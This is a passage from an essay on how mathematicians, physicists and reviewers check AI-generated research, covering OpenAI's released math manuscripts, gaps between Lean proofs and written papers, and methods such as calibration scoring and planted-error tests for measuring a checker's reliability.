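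They then tested whether AI models could pass for additional specialists. A model passed if including its answers did not lower the group's agreement. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, passed. But the specialists agreed so little among themselves that a model could disagree with them fairly often and still pass.

### When specialist opinion is the answer key

This way of scoring has a more basic problem, which most of the studies above share. If specialists' opinions are the standard, the specialists can't be wrong. Suppose that a specialist judges 80 percent of steps in a set of proofs correctly, and that an AI system judges a share *a* of them correctly, with mistakes that are independent of hers. They will agree on

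0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*)

of the steps. A system that is always right will agree with her 80 percent of the time and will appear to make mistakes on a fifth of the steps. A system that copies all her mistakes will get a perfect score. In the virus study, a model that correctly contradicted all three specialists would likewise have counted against itself.

Using several specialists helps only if they make different mistakes. A checker learns little from agreeing with the panel in a study like this unless someone has shown by other means that the panel was right.

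Carrying out the idea is the clearest way to rely less on reviewers' opinions. In the follow-up by Si and colleagues, the first reviewers had predicted how well each method would work, and experiments then measured it. Opinion still played a part, because specialists scored the finished papers, and those scores also reflect taste and how well somebody executed the idea. Comparing the original predictions directly with the measured results would remove more of the opinion, though novelty and excitement would remain matters of judgement.

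Researchers can also check a system's choice of ideas against later papers. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) broke papers about language models down into 273 recurring ideas and used papers from before 2025 to train a system that scores combinations of them. When the system selected less than 1 percent of the possible combinations, its choices appeared in papers from 2025 35.9 times as often as chance would predict. For strictly new combinations, the figure reached only 3.24. No rater's opinion of the system could affect which papers people wrote in 2025. But the test measures whether researchers pursued a combination and conference reviewers accepted the result, so it still depends on their opinions, and a published paper may still rest on a faulty experiment. Researchers could test specialists in the same way, by recording their ratings of ideas now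 and comparing them with what happens later.

A third approach is to change something that shouldn't affect a conclusion and check whether it does. Can, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines*, used software to turn measurements from 10,370 brain scans into claims about ageing and dementia. The software worded the claims using fixed templates, not a language model. Specialists in neuroscience, geriatrics and radiology each rated the same 60 claims for qualities such as plausibility and clarity. Separately, the researchers tested whether claims still held when they changed the data or the method of analysis.

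In one of these tests, two programs measured the volumes of brain regions in the same scans. The overall pattern was much the same, but the regions that most strongly supported a claim were largely different, and all eight comparisons counted as fragile. A fragile claim may still be true, and the size of the disagreement depended on the statistical model. But a radiologist can find either program's results plausible, because both include regions that might well shrink with age or disease. Reading one set of results more carefully would not tell her that the other program had picked out different regions.

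Such tests take much more work than asking for an opinion. The 43 projects in the follow-up study took more than 4,000 hours of work, while a review of a finished project took less than an hour on average.

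## Mathematicians, physicists and amateurs facing AI results in 2025 and 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub. A proof can't be tested by trying it out, as an idea about prompting can, so mathematicians had to read the manuscripts themselves or rely on computer checks, which had been done for some of them.

### What OpenAI released

The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Some of the claims would be historic if correct. One would greatly narrow where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.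 thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who thinks a person who proved this would instantly win a Fields Medal.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions.

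Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. If outside specialists found it within a day, that is some evidence that they can check such papers, but if OpenAI found it, the episode isn't evidence either way.

Reports also give different figures for how many results have a formal proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's introduction to the repository for a figure of roughly 42 percent of the main results. Information Age (2026) gives 300 main results, and *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives 162 papers. These figures may nearly agree, since 42 percent of 722 manuscripts is 303, close to the 300 results, and 42 percent of 372 families is 156, close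 to the 162 papers.

The Lean code that accompanies a family of manuscripts may not prove the family's main theorem. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 families and labelled 19 as having the main result formalised and five as having only companion results formalised. In one family, the code covered supporting lemmas from four of the nine manuscripts. These labels are based on reading the files and their documentation without running the code.

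Infobae's overview of 29 November still gave the 42 percent figure. Human readers have to check the other results, and they need much more time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians says that its involvement does not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* nevertheless describes the group as having confirmed them.

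### Specialists who could not follow the papers

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved. He found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field. According to Infobae, he considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

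Lee's colleague knew the problem well, and he easily noticed that he could not judge the paper. But he could not tell from his confusion whether the proof was wrong, badly written or beyond him.

Lee asked ChatGPT, which called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" and said that nobody should cite it without a complete expert audit. This doesn't help much either, because to interpret the verdict she would need to know how often the model wrongly dismisses correct proofs of that difficulty.

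Readable papers can cause the opposite problem. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao argues that human authors leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. An AI-written proof may present its routine and difficult steps as equally easy, or dwell on trivialities and hurry through the new part. A checker could then follow every sentence and pay the least attention where a mistake is most likely. Tao is describing his experience and has not measured how many errors readers miss in such texts, but the experiments in which longer AI explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate are consistent with his argument.

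### What a formal proof settles

To prove a theorem formally in Lean, someone writes it in Lean's language, defines every term in it and supplies the steps of the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and Tao points out that the proof's correctness no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. It also doesn't depend on the reader's skill at finding errors, so a person who finds only 30 percent of them can rely on the kernel to check the steps.

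Formal checking is also the best available way to handle the volume of AI-generated proofs, since human referees get tired and have other work to do. *Turing Agent* (2026) argues that it can keep up with AI systems because one small trusted kernel certifies every proof.

The kernel cannot tell whether the formal theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose that somebody sets out to prove that every network of a certain kind has some property, but writes a definition that no network satisfies. The theorem is then true of nothing, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Definitions cause trouble without computers too. DeMillo and Lipton use the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

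*V* − *E* + *F* = 2,

where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a hundred years to settle on a definition that excludes such shapes.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why no further program can close this gap completely. A computer can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, so someone would first have to translate the original question into formal language, and the same doubt would apply to that translation.

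| Question about an AI-generated proof | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | Lean's kernel |
| Does the formal statement mean what the theorem means? | Someone who knows the subject and can read Lean |
| Does the written paper make the same argument as the code? | Someone who compares the two |
| Is the result new? | Someone who knows the literature |

Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives the example of a formalisation project on Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles. The project's main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results, and a software tool picked out 14 of them for a person to read.

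People make mistakes even when they only have to check a theorem's statement and not its proof. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorem statements into Lean by hand and reviewed them. AI models then found mistakes in the translations for 11 of the papers, and the mathematicians examined these findings and made the corrections. So more than a fifth of the translated statements were still wrong after human review. In seven other cases, the published paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Human readers had presumably supplied it without noticing.

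AI systems also make such mistakes when they translate mathematics into Lean. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), four specialists in mathematical optimization compared 20 research papers with an AI system's Lean versions. They found 21 statements, spread over seven papers, that did not faithfully reproduce the original, although Lean had accepted all of the code. In a similar case from the OpenAI release, one manuscript requires a shape built from flat pieces such as triangles, but the Lean version drops the requirement that the shape be two-dimensional. *LeanReviewBench* notes that OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission, but a reader who sees only that a Lean proof exists will not learn of it.

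### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

OpenAI's best-known result shows that a paper and its formal proof can differ in another way. On 8 September 2026, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI said it can, and published a written proof and a Lean version.

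Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two. They begin with a school-sized example of what can go wrong. Someone wants to prove that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. He wrongly factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that neither factor is negative. At *x* = 0, his version gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write this proof in Lean. It used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is right, but the proof the person wrote is still wrong.

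The researchers found two similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a step that bounds the solution of an equation and its derivatives, or rates of change, in terms of a given function *F*. The paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* to control *m* derivatives of the solution, while the Lean code uses *m* + 5. The code therefore proves a weaker bound, and Lean has not confirmed the one in the paper. The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The code reaches a different bound by a different argument, and neither bound can easily replace the other.

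None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they are not claiming that it is. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If Hansen and OpenAI are both right, a mathematician can rely on the code to know whether a flow can break down, but she has to check for herself any bound she wants to reuse from the paper.

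To find the mismatches, the researchers had to follow both the written argument and the code, specialist work that they call delicate and very time-consuming. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage and told it what they suspected, it described the mismatch in about three minutes. These exchanges don't show that it would have found the problem unprompted.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result covers all conceivable texts, but a specialist may well be able to compare a single paper with its code. For now, Bastounis and colleagues recommend that such papers go through the same peer review as any others.

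### Whether an unreadable proof is worth having

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have doubted the value of mechanical proof since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In November 2026 DeMillo and Lipton applied this argument to OpenAI's release, which they call industrial pollution. They object that nobody can be sure the formal definitions are right, that the checking software may have bugs, and that a proof nobody can read is useless even if it is correct.

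The mistakes in the *Annals* translations show that their worry about definitions is well founded. They also have evidence of bugs. In 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple process of halving and tripling numbers. Nanoda, an independent program for checking Lean proofs, missed the error too. The two programs shared a weakness, so their agreement was less reliable than it seemed.

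Other parts of their argument are weaker. They say that anyone who accepts a Lean proof must trust the language model that generated it, but the kernel checks the steps regardless of who or what wrote them. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawals as evidence that the checking process is fragile. thezvi reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs, which if anything counts in favour of formal checking. Bugs in the kernel are serious, but after fixing one, programmers can recheck every earlier proof with the corrected kernel, something nobody can do with twenty years of referees' reports.

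The objection about usefulness doesn't depend on any of this. A mathematician who learns only that a theorem is true cannot take its method to another problem. Tao largely agrees, though he values formal checking more highly. He regards verification as one stage, after which somebody has to explain the proof, other mathematicians have to absorb it, and eventually it has to enter the textbooks. He expects AI-generated proofs to pile up at every stage because people cannot work through them as fast as models produce them.

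A person can be justified in believing a formally proved theorem that she doesn't understand. If she then reads the paper and feels convinced, that isn't evidence that she checked it well, because she already knew the theorem was true. DeMillo and Lipton suggest a more demanding test for AI companies, in which they pick one theorem and send somebody to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions from the floor. Someone who had only been persuaded by the text would probably struggle to do this.

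### Physicists and AI-generated results

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced another result connected with a million-dollar problem, but did not release the proof. The result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the basis of physicists' understanding of particles and forces. The theory's predictions match experiments, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined. OpenAI says its model has done so in 1,147 pages. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

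At ten pages a day, one reading would take 115 working days. It is harder to say how much it would mean if the committee were convinced. Most physicists assume the theory is sound because experiments support it, so years of successful work with it would not have tested whether they notice a gap in a proof that the theory exists. A member who has written rigorous proofs of this kind has contributory expertise in the task, but one who has only used the theory may not. Five people who discuss the proof as they read it will also make fewer than five independent judgements. Outsiders cannot look for anything the committee missed until the proof is public.

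Other physicists could read Stephen Hsu's paper and disagree about it openly. Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published it in *Physics Letters B* in 2025. It is about whether quantum mechanics could be altered in a particular way and still be compatible with relativity, and Hsu said its main idea came from GPT-5. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected that the criterion GPT-5 proposed did not bear on the paper's question, and Hsu defended the paper.

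If Oppenheim is right, the paper resembles a formal proof of the wrong theorem, in which a reader can check each calculation and find no error. Hsu and the journal's reviewers were trained to judge such work, so several competent people would have made the same mistake. But the dispute alone doesn't prove that they did. Physicists also disagree about papers written without AI, and a reader who can't follow the argument about relativity can rely only on the opinions of two specialists.

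### Results from outside the field

Researchers can also misjudge a result because they don't know what its terms mean in a neighbouring field. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, corrected them. "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Checking the proofs more carefully would not have revealed the mistake, because the proofs were fine.

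Some people do recognise their limits. Tao reports that the same website has received dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that in several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to check them. This is honest and useful, but someone else then has to do the checking. A substantial number of the proofs still have no expert volunteer to check them.

Other people are convinced that they have made a discovery with the help of a large language model (LLM). *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a September 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, warns that many more people have been fooled into believing this than have made real breakthroughs. It asks readers to test their ideas even if they feel sure of them. One commenter recognised his own situation in the post but half-convinced himself that it did not apply to him.

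His reaction is easy to understand, because the warning is about most people and he knew the details of his own idea. But the feeling of being an exception is weak evidence of being one. Suppose that one in a hundred such people has made a real discovery. Suppose also that 90 percent of those who have, and 60 percent of those who haven't, feel that the warning doesn't apply to them. Among those who feel this way, the share with a real discovery is

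0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) = 1.5 percent.

The feeling raises his chance of being right from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. These percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever people who are wrong feel exceptional nearly as often as people who are right. The comment also shows that someone can accept a general statement about human error and fail to apply it to his own case.

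### Fabricated references

Judging a physics paper takes years of training, but almost anyone can check whether a cited article exists. Even so, a 2026 analysis of 2.5 million papers found fabricated references in nearly 3,000 of them, or a little over one in a thousand. In each case, the authors, reviewers and editors had all let an invented source through.

Lack of expertise can't explain most of these failures. The authors either didn't check the references or, like Maxim Topaz with his commentary, checked them and still missed one. A specialist who would immediately spot a misused survival model may never question a plausible title by a familiar author.

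The share leaves out the invented references that authors and reviewers removed before publication, so it doesn't give a detection rate, and neither do the mistakes that survived review at AI conferences. An invented reference also doesn't prove that the paper's conclusions are wrong or that an AI system wrote the rest of it.

### How often such failures happen

Nearly all these cases can establish that something happens but not how often, because people report striking failures and rarely mention the many papers they judged correctly. For example, the cases show that experienced mathematicians sometimes cannot read a paper on a problem they know, and that Lean can accept code that departs from the paper it accompanies. Reported successes are selective too. OpenAI's 372 families came from about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the ones its model failed to solve.

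thezvi tries to infer a rate from the OpenAI release. Many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so if the manuscripts contained many, more would have come to light. There is something to this, and it has become more persuasive with time, since Infobae still mentioned only three withdrawals at the end of November. But the argument depends on how many manuscripts people have read closely and how well they read them.

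About 420 of the manuscripts may have no formal proof. If a tenth of those contain a serious error, 42 are flawed. If specialists have carefully read one in ten manuscripts and find 30 percent of the serious errors in those they read, they will have exposed only one or two so far. Three withdrawals are therefore compatible with many undiscovered errors or very few.

First Proof, a project that Tao describes, better shows how such a rate could be measured. Mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never published, and experts referee the AI systems' solutions. In the second batch, seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of four systems. The organisers also count failures, so the result is a real success rate, though it covers only ten problems and measures the performance of the AI systems, not the referees.

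OpenAI's manuscripts could provide similar evidence about the people who check them. The company plans to add more formal proofs, so specialists could record now which of the theorems without one they believe, and how confidently, and later compare their verdicts with what Lean accepts. The comparison would be imperfect because, as the Navier–Stokes case shows, a formal proof can establish a theorem without showing that the written argument a specialist rejected was correct.

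## How to test one's own ability to check

If a mathematician writes down today which of OpenAI's unformalised theorems she believes, it may be years before formal proofs show whether she was right. Someone who checks clinical studies may never find out. But psychologists and risk analysts have developed ways to score judgement without relying on people's self-assessments, and a researcher can adapt them to her own checking.

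### Consistency when nobody knows the answers

*Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) turns the idea that experts tell different cases apart, and do so consistently, into a measure that needs no answer key. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index is a ratio:

index = variation between cases / variation between repeated judgements of the same case.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each rate three papers from 0 (sound) to 10 (worthless), then rate the same papers again three months later.

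| | Sound paper | Paper with a minor flaw | Paper with a fatal flaw | Variation between papers | Variation between readings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Ben | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Clara | 7, 9 | 4, 6 | 1, 3 | 18 | 2 | 9 |

Anna's average ratings for the three papers are 2, 5 and 8, and her overall average is 5. The variation between papers is the sum of the squared distances of the three averages from 5, multiplied by the number of readings and divided by one less than the number of papers: 2 × (9 + 0 + 9) / 2 = 18. Each of her six ratings is one point away from her average for that paper, so the squared distances add up to 6. Dividing by the number of papers gives a variation within papers of 2. The ratio of the two variations is 18/2 = 9.

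Ben's rating of each paper changes by four points between readings, but his averages for the best and worst papers differ by only two, so a single rating from him is weak evidence of a paper's quality. Clara's index is as high as Anna's, even though Clara ranks the papers in reverse order of quality. She might do this if she judged papers by their prose and a language model wrote the fatally flawed one. A low index therefore shows that a checker is unreliable, but a high index doesn't show that her ratings are correct.

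On tasks with known answers, the index follows accuracy to some extent. When twelve experienced golfers putted at targets, their ranking on the index correlated at 0.68 with their ranking on accuracy. Among twenty students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. But golfers see where the ball stops, so they are unlikely to become consistently wrong the way Clara is.

A checker who remembers her first rating of a paper will tend to repeat it. A colleague can make this less likely by changing the paper's title and wording before the checker reads it again.

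### Questions from one's own field with known answers

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, developed a method that would expose Clara. Before experts estimate something unknown, such as how far melting ice will raise the sea, they answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give a low value that they think the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50 percent chance and a high value with a 95 percent chance.

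If she judges her uncertainty correctly, about 5 percent of the true values will fall below her range, 45 percent in its lower part, 45 percent in its upper part and 5 percent above it. Call these expected shares *p*ᵢ and the actual shares *s*ᵢ. With *N* questions, the distance between them is

2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The method turns this distance into a probability that an expert whose ranges were exactly right would do at least this badly by luck.

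| Ten questions | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | Probability of doing this badly by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with reasonable ranges | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert with ranges that are too narrow | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

An expert could do well on this score by giving enormous ranges, so the method also rewards her for being informative.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports results for 516 experts in 49 studies, on subjects from volcanoes to air traffic control. Only 133, or 26 percent, reached the usual threshold of 0.05. About 95 percent should have reached it if all of them had judged their uncertainty correctly. The researchers advocate the method, and experts whose ranges were slightly faulty were less likely to pass if they answered more questions. Still, most experts evidently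 misjudged how much they knew about their own subject.

Luck alone does not explain the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average score was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffles. If the members had been equally good, luck would have produced two or three such studies. Giving more weight to the experts who had scored well also beat treating everyone equally in 42 of the 49 studies, on questions that the researchers had not used to set the weights. Cooke writes in Resources that good forecasting "does not correlate with citations, status, or blue ribbons", which fits what DellaVigna and Pope found among economists.

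A checker can use the method whenever she is about to learn a number. Before rerunning the analyses in ten papers, she could write down a range for each paper's main result. If six results fall outside her ranges, she is too sure of herself. This tests how well she judges numbers, but she could give sensible ranges and still overlook the faulty line of code that produced a result.

### Scoring confidence in single verdicts

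Most of a checker's verdicts are not numbers. She thinks that a step is valid or that it isn't, and she is more or less sure. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how good such probabilities are. It is the average of

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is flawed and 0 if it is sound. A perfect score is 0.

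| Claim | Checker's probability that it is flawed | Truth | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes add up | 10% | Sound | 0.01 |
| Drug exposure starts at the right time | 80% | Flawed | 0.04 |
| Statistical test suits the data | 30% | Sound | 0.09 |
| Laboratory values are comparable | 10% | Flawed | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.24 |

Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. This checker did hardly any better, even though three of her four judgements were on the correct side of 50 percent. Most of her penalty comes from the laboratory values, which she was almost certain were fine. If she had put the chance of a flaw there at 40 percent, she would still have been wrong, but her average would have been 0.125.

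The comparison with 0.25 is fair only when half of the claims are flawed. If a share *p* of them are flawed, a person can score *p*(1 − *p*) by answering *p* every time. With one flawed claim in ten, that score is 0.09, so a checker who scores 0.10 has done worse than someone who gave the same answer every time without reading the claims.

To get a useful score, she has to give a probability for every part of the paper, including the parts that worry her least. If she scores only the passages that made her pause, she will leave out errors like the one in the laboratory values. She also needs to check calibration separately, because the Brier score combines it with discrimination. If only 60 of the 100 claims she rated 90 percent likely to be sound turn out to be sound, she knows how much to lower her confidence.

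### Whether training improves calibration

People can learn to give better probabilities. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. A shorter course of three sessions worked about as well.

The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to other tasks, with modest gains on several related kinds of question and none on two others. A checker who becomes well calibrated on trivia questions therefore can't assume she is also well calibrated on proofs, and she would do better to practise on the kind of verdict she will have to give.

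In the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournaments on world politics, a training module that took less than an hour improved people's Brier scores by roughly 6 to 11 percent over four years. The module taught forecasters how to weigh evidence as well as calibration, so the gain wasn't due only to calibration. The questions were new each year but always of much the same kind.

This kind of training could help a checker who overestimates the share of errors she catches, like the one in the first worked example, but it doesn't teach anyone to find errors.

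### A planted-error test for one person

To measure her detection rate, a reader needs papers with known errors. One colleague can organise the test, with some help from a second.

1. The colleague picks papers of the kind that the checker usually reads, preferably recent ones that she hasn't seen.
2. He plants errors in some of the papers and leaves others as they are. For each error, he writes down where it is and what she would have to point out to get credit.
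3. He gives her newly formatted files without any editing history. She doesn't know how many errors there are, what kinds to expect or which papers are untouched.
4. She spends as long on each paper as she normally would. She writes down every objection, and for each section the probability that it contains an error.
5. The colleague compares her objections with his list. A specialist who doesn't know which passages he changed judges the objections that match nothing on it.
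6. The colleague shows her the errors she missed.

The colleague should know things that she doesn't. If he learned statistics from the same textbook, he will plant errors that both of them know about, and she will do well. A statistician should plant the errors in a statistical model, and a programmer should plant the ones in the code. An AI system can suggest errors, but somebody has to confirm that each one is wrong. Litvak, who prepared his test with an AI system's help, only spot-checked his 100 errors and admits that this makes him somewhat uneasy.

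It is also easy to plant errors that are too obvious. Litvak's first set was so basic that the AI systems found nearly all of the errors, so he made the test harder, partly by deleting text. He removed the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. A test for people should include such omissions too, because there is no faulty sentence to find and the reader must notice that something is missing.

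*Auditing AI peer reviewers* is a good model for spreading the errors. Its test used 30 preprints, each in a clean version and three altered ones. An altered version normally contained four errors, one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general reasoning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. A person should get only one version of each paper, since comparing two would show her what had changed. She should also agree not to look up the original, which a few of the BMJ's reviewers did.

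Even so, she will know she is being tested and may read more carefully than usual. With her consent, the colleague could instead slip an altered paper into her ordinary work every few weeks and tell her as soon as she gives her verdict. Airport security does the same with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

### Counting false alarms

A detection rate means little without a count of false alarms. Suppose Dana and Erik each check the same 50 passages, of which 10 contain an error and 40 are sound.

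| | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Sound passages marked as errors, out of 40 | 4 | 24 |
| Share of objections that are right | 8/12 = 67% | 8/32 = 25% |
| Chance that a passage without an objection contains an error | 2/38 = 5% | 2/18 = 11% |

Both have a detection rate of 80 percent, but three out of four of Erik's objections are wrong. His approval is also less reliable than Dana's, because he objects to most of the sound passages.

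The specialist who judges the objections that aren't on the colleague's list needs to be able to mark them as ambiguous, as well as right or wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* sorts the objections to its clean copies into confirmed problems, false alarms and ambiguous cases. The ambiguous ones shouldn't be counted as false alarms, but the checker should know how many there were.

### How many errors a test needs

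Finding 8 of 10 planted errors doesn't prove that a person can check well, because the result is reasonably compatible with any true detection rate between 44 and 97 percent. Someone with a rate of 44 percent would find eight or more about once in forty attempts, and someone with a rate of 97 percent would find eight or fewer about as rarely.

| Errors found | Plausible range for the true detection rate |
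|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

It takes even more errors to show that she misses hardly any. If she misses 5 percent of errors, her chance of finding all of *n* errors is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent only when *n* reaches 59, so she must find 59 errors without missing one to claim a miss rate below 5 percent. If she misses one, the test must contain 93 errors.

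At two errors per paper, she needs 30 papers to test herself on 59 errors. That will take 90 working days if she gives each paper the three days that Gusev and Bernal Neira allow. She can test a weaker claim with fewer papers. If she finds all 14 errors in seven papers, she can rule out a miss rate above 20 percent. She can learn from a poor result even sooner, because someone who finds only 2 of 10 errors almost certainly doesn't find 80 percent of errors in general.

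A reader could save time by testing herself on single pages, but she would probably overestimate how well she can check a whole paper. On a single page she knows roughly where to look, while in a whole paper she also has to decide which of a hundred passages to check.

Each kind of claim needs its own test. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, one AI system found 91 percent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but 27 percent of the citation errors. The epidemiologist with the kidney study would score well on a test with ten errors in study design, but her score wouldn't show whether she could check the survival model.

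Testing every kind of claim is too much work for most people. To show a miss rate below 5 percent in each of six kinds, a checker would have to find a total of 354 errors without missing one. She would do better to start with the kind she most often approves without help. If she does badly on it but understands the missed errors as soon as she is shown them, she should read more slowly or use a checklist. If she doesn't understand them right away, she should send such claims to someone else.

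### AI reviewers as an aid

She can also hand part of the search to an AI system whose detection rate somebody has measured. Even combined, the systems in Litvak's test missed seven of the 100 errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, for example, he had deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. No system flagged the omission, though he thinks a careful reviewer certainly would.

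A checker who relies on AI reviewers should therefore look for omissions herself. Before reading the paper, she could list what a study of this kind ought to report, then check what is missing.

Her instructions also affect how many errors the AI finds. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the same AI agent with the same tools found 29 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61 percent when given long instructions on what to verify. In the machine-learning papers, the figures were 34 and 73 percent. On the astrophysics papers, the agent with the short instruction read the paper and replied. It ran no code, although it could have. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 scripts to test calculations.

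Even then, the agent never opened the cited papers. Skepthical, an AI reviewer that the researchers built, has to retrieve them. It found 47 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27 percent. It also had the best total there, at 71 percent. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, retrieval made little difference, and GPT-5.5 with long instructions had the best total, at 81 percent. Newer models have appeared since, so these percentages are probably too low now, but the advice to tell a system exactly what to open and recalculate is likely to stay useful for longer.

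Litvak did not measure false alarms, but *Auditing AI peer reviewers* did. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the objections to clean papers were clearly false. Mathematical objections were false much more often, at 30 percent in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning for the leading models. These figures depend on automated judges, and one of Skepthical's own modules decided whether a mathematical objection was false. People checked the automated judgments for only one paper, and only those about detections.

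How much an AI reviewer helps depends on whether the checker recognises its correct objections. Suppose again that half of all papers have one flaw. The checker finds 30 percent of flaws and the AI finds 70 percent, independently of her. If she accepts every correct objection, they find 79 percent together, and the chance that a paper they pass has a flaw is 17 percent, compared with 41 percent when she checks alone. But if she dismisses half of the correct objections to flaws she hadn't seen herself, they find only about 55 percent, and that chance is 31 percent.

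### Who can judge an AI reviewer's objections

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 specialist scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which took them 469 hours. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers, and the rest came from three AI models that could also read the papers' code and supplementary files.

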